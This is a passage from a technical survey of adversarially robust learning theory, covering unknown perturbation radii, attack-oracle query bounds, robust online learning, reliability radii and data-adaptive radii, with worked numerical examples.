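| True radius | Robust risk if the point 1 gets label 1 | Robust risk if it gets label 0 |
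|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1.5 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The better label depends on the radius, but the examples look the same for both radii, so more data cannot help. Realizability would have ruled out the radius 1.5.

The learner can get the missing information from a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a point x, the oracle either confirms that the classifier is constant on the perturbation set of x or returns a point in that set that the classifier labels differently from x. In the example, one query is enough. The learner submits the classifier that labels the point 1 as 1, together with x = 2.5, and the oracle returns the point 1 only if the radius is 1.5.

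In general, the learner lists all subsets of the sample on which some member of H is robust at some radius, and sorts them by the largest such radius. It then uses the oracle in a binary search to find where the true radius falls in the list. A sample of m examples has at most 2ᵐ such subsets, so the search takes about m steps of at most m queries each, or up to about a million queries for 1,000 examples. The learner keeps the largest subset that is realizable at the true radius and continues as in the realizable setting. Sorting up to 2ᵐ subsets is computationally infeasible, but the theorem bounds only the number of examples and queries.

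Queries also suffice if the family is a union of finitely many nested families, such as balls of unknown radius in one of four norms. They can fail when two radii vary independently. For example, let the data lie at −3 with label 0 and at 3 with label 1, and let H be the thresholds. The adversary can move points left of zero by less than a and points right of zero by less than b. If a + b = 6, the open balls around the two data points meet at a − 3, so the only robust threshold is t = a − 3. After any finite number of answers, infinitely many values of a can remain possible, and every wrong threshold has robust risk 1/2.

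A classifier that may abstain on altered points avoids this problem without any queries. The learner finds one threshold for the largest possible left ball and another for the largest possible right ball, and predicts only where the two agree. In the example, it labels −3 and 3 correctly and abstains everywhere between them. Lechner and colleagues count an abstention as an error only on an unaltered point. Their guarantee may therefore be of little use to someone who needs an answer, because it allows the classifier to abstain on every altered point.

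### Learning from attacks alone

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, assume that the learner knows nothing about the perturbation sets and has only a perfect attack oracle. Their basic method for the realizable setting uses an online learner:

1. The online learner proposes a classifier.
2. The oracle attacks the classifier on each training example in turn.
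3. If an attack finds a misclassified point z, the online learner updates on z with the label of the original example.
4. The method stops after a full pass through the sample without a successful attack.

The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension L of the class, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every online learner while some member of H still fits all the labels. Some member of H is robust on the whole sample, so it labels all the returned points correctly. An optimal online learner therefore makes at most L mistakes on these points, and the method stops within L + 1 passes, or m(L + 1) queries. Its output makes no robust errors on the sample, and on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough.

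L is never below d and can be much larger. A set of 1,024 thresholds has d = 1 but L = 10, because an adversary can force one mistake each time it halves the set of remaining thresholds. For all thresholds on the real line, L is infinite.

Some dependence on L is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues fix a distribution that the learner knows, then secretly choose one of n thresholds and perturbation sets that this threshold classifies robustly. Even with unlimited data, the learner needs on the order of log n queries to find a robust classifier. For a general class, the lower bound is only of order log log L, but it grows without limit as L does. A class is therefore learnable in this model exactly when L is finite. Thresholds on the real line are not learnable in this model, although they are easy to learn when only the radius of a ball is unknown.

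When L is much larger than d, the basic method needs far more examples than a learner that knows the perturbation sets. In 2021 Montasser and colleagues removed the dependence on L from the number of examples by using the method as the RERM in a boosting scheme. Up to logarithmic factors, the scheme uses d·d*²/ε examples, but the bound on queries became exponential in d²·d*², which is 8,100 for half-spaces in nine dimensions.

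Bagging improves both bounds. Each voter comes from one run of the basic method, and order d* + log(1/δ) voters are enough. Bagging therefore makes at most about m(L + 1)(d* + log(1/δ)) queries, where m is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Montasser describes this as an improvement from exponential to polynomial in d and d*, with L still a factor.

Perfect attack oracles are generally intractable, so Montasser and colleagues also consider a classifier that keeps learning after deployment. Whenever an attack succeeds, the online learner sees the altered point and its correct label, and updates. If some member of H has zero robust risk, at most L attacks succeed, whatever the attacker does. Someone must notice each successful attack and supply the label. The guarantee for a classifier that stays fixed after training is weaker. It covers only attacks by the program that attacked the classifier in training,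 and only if that program does not adapt.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies an adversary that chooses the original examples as well as the perturbations. The learner has a finite list of N candidate perturbation sets for each point, for instance balls of N different radii, and sees the original example after each prediction. It runs one online learner per candidate, predicts with the majority and drops every online learner that errs. When none are left, it starts again with all of them. Each wrong majority vote removes at least half of the remaining online learners. The one with the true perturbation sets errs at most L′ times, where L′ is a version of the Littlestone dimension for those sets, so there are at most L′ restarts. For N ≥ 2, the method therefore makes at most on the order of (L′ + 1)·log N mistakes.

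Ashkezari leaves open the case of infinite families, including structured ones. A fine grid of radii does not obviously solve the problem for balls. If the true radius lies between two grid values, a learner that uses the smaller value may face attacks it has not allowed for, and there may be no robust classifier at the larger value.

### Predictions with their own radius

A learner can also leave r unspecified and report a radius with each prediction. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023), the learner receives a point z and outputs a label and a reliability radius η. If the adversary moved the original point by less than η, the label is guaranteed to be the original point's label. The learner abstains if it cannot guarantee even the label of z itself. The guarantee requires the target to belong to H and the labels to be noise-free, but the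 target need not be robust at any particular radius.

Any classifier in H that makes no ordinary errors on the sample could be the target. The learner sets η to the distance from z to the nearest point where two of these classifiers disagree, or where they all give a label different from the one they give z. No learner can guarantee a larger radius, because the original point could lie just beyond this distance and have the other label.

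Suppose the targets are half-planes whose boundary passes through the origin, and the sample is (10, 1) with label 1 and (10, −1) with label 0. The boundary must pass between the two points, so its slope lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The possible targets disagree in the double wedge where |y| is less than 0.1·|x|, and η is a point's Euclidean distance to that wedge.

| Received point z | Label | Reliability radius η |
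|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 2.59 |
| (4, 1) | 1 | 0.60 |
| (4, 0.2) | abstains | none |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 2.59 |

More examples narrow the wedge. If the true boundary is the horizontal axis, the radius at (4, 3) approaches 3, which is the distance to that boundary.

In higher dimensions, Balcan and colleagues compute η by searching for the point closest to z where two half-spaces that both fit the sample disagree. The constraints of this optimisation problem are non-convex, so a solver may miss the closest point and return a radius that is too large, which would invalidate the guarantee.

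An adversary can also move a point to a place where the reliability radius is small. Balcan and colleagues bounded how often this matters for half-spaces through the origin when the data have a log-concave distribution with mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, such as a standard Gaussian. After any attack of strength η₁, the radius is still at least η₂ for a share of the data of at least

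1 − 2(η₁ + η₂),

minus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. The points lost lie in a strip of half-width η₁ + η₂ around the true boundary. With η₁ = η₂ = 0.05, the guarantee covers at least 80% of the data in the limit. For a Gaussian the exact share is 92%.

This guarantee is stronger than the usual certificate of robustness, which guarantees only that the prediction does not change within a ball, so a constant classifier satisfies it everywhere. But reliability radii depend heavily on the choice of H. If H contains two classifiers that fit the sample but disagree at z, the learner must abstain at z. Large neural networks can fit many different labellings, so for a class of such networks the learner may have to abstain almost everywhere. Balcan and colleagues left open how to implement their method efficiently for neural networks.

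### Radii that follow the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple model. This can happen when a fixed radius makes balls with different labels overlap, as with the four points in the plane. A radius that varies from point to point can be smaller where the classes are close and larger where they are far apart.

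Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, start from the most accurate classifier on the data and give every other point in the space the label of its nearest data point. They ask for robustness around each data point x on the region of points closer to x than to any data point of the other class. The resulting classifier is robust on all these regions and loses no accuracy. No equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every point. For the four points in the plane, the regions contain balls of radius 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

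Chowdhury and Urner define an adaptive robust loss on the same principle. A classifier incurs this loss at x if it mislabels x, or if its label changes within the largest ball around x on which the most accurate classifier is constant. By definition, the most accurate classifier has the lowest adaptive robust risk, so the conflict disappears.

A learner cannot evaluate this loss directly, because the loss depends on the most accurate classifier, which is unknown. Chowdhury and Urner estimate each radius from the sample as c times the distance to the nearest training point with a different label. If c is at most 1/2, open balls around training points with different labels never overlap. The estimate can still be too large, because a small sample may not include the closest points with a different label.

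They then replace each training point with random points from its ball and use the nearest-neighbour classifier. For noise-free labels in the unit cube and c = 1/2, they prove that its ordinary risk falls below any ε with enough data. The number of examples they prove is enough contains the factor (3√p/s)^p, where s is chosen so that points within s of the boundary have total probability at most ε. For s = 0.1, this factor is 1,800 in two dimensions and about 6 × 10¹⁹ in ten. The theorem covers only ordinary risk, so it shows that the added points do not harm accuracy but not that they make the classifier robust.

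Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove robustness, but only in the limit of infinite data. They take a vote of the k nearest training points and test it on slightly smaller regions than the ideal ones. For ordinary accuracy, k only needs to grow without limit and more slowly than m, the number of training points. For robustness on the regions, k must also grow faster than log m. Suppose each label is right with probability 75%. A vote of 11 neighbours is then wrong 3.4% of the time, which hardly affects accuracy. But 1,000 training points contain about 90 separate groups of 11, and with 96% probability at least one of these groups gives the wrong label. If that group's location is within the region around x, the adversary can move x there and cause an error.

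These guarantees hold for every distribution, but the number of examples needed depends on the distribution and has no general upper bound, because no hypothesis class limits the possibilities. However, Lechner and colleagues give a sample bound for the case where the space splits into k known regions, each with its own unknown radius. Their classifier may abstain on altered points, and the number of examples needed grows like k⁶/ε².

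Adaptive radii also do not limit what an attacker can do, so robustness and accuracy still conflict when the attacker has a fixed radius. In the four-point example, an adversary who can move every point by 0.5 defeats the most accurate classifier at both left points, giving it a robust risk of 1/2. A classifier that gives both left points the same label can lower the robust risk to 1/4, but its ordinary error is then 1/4.
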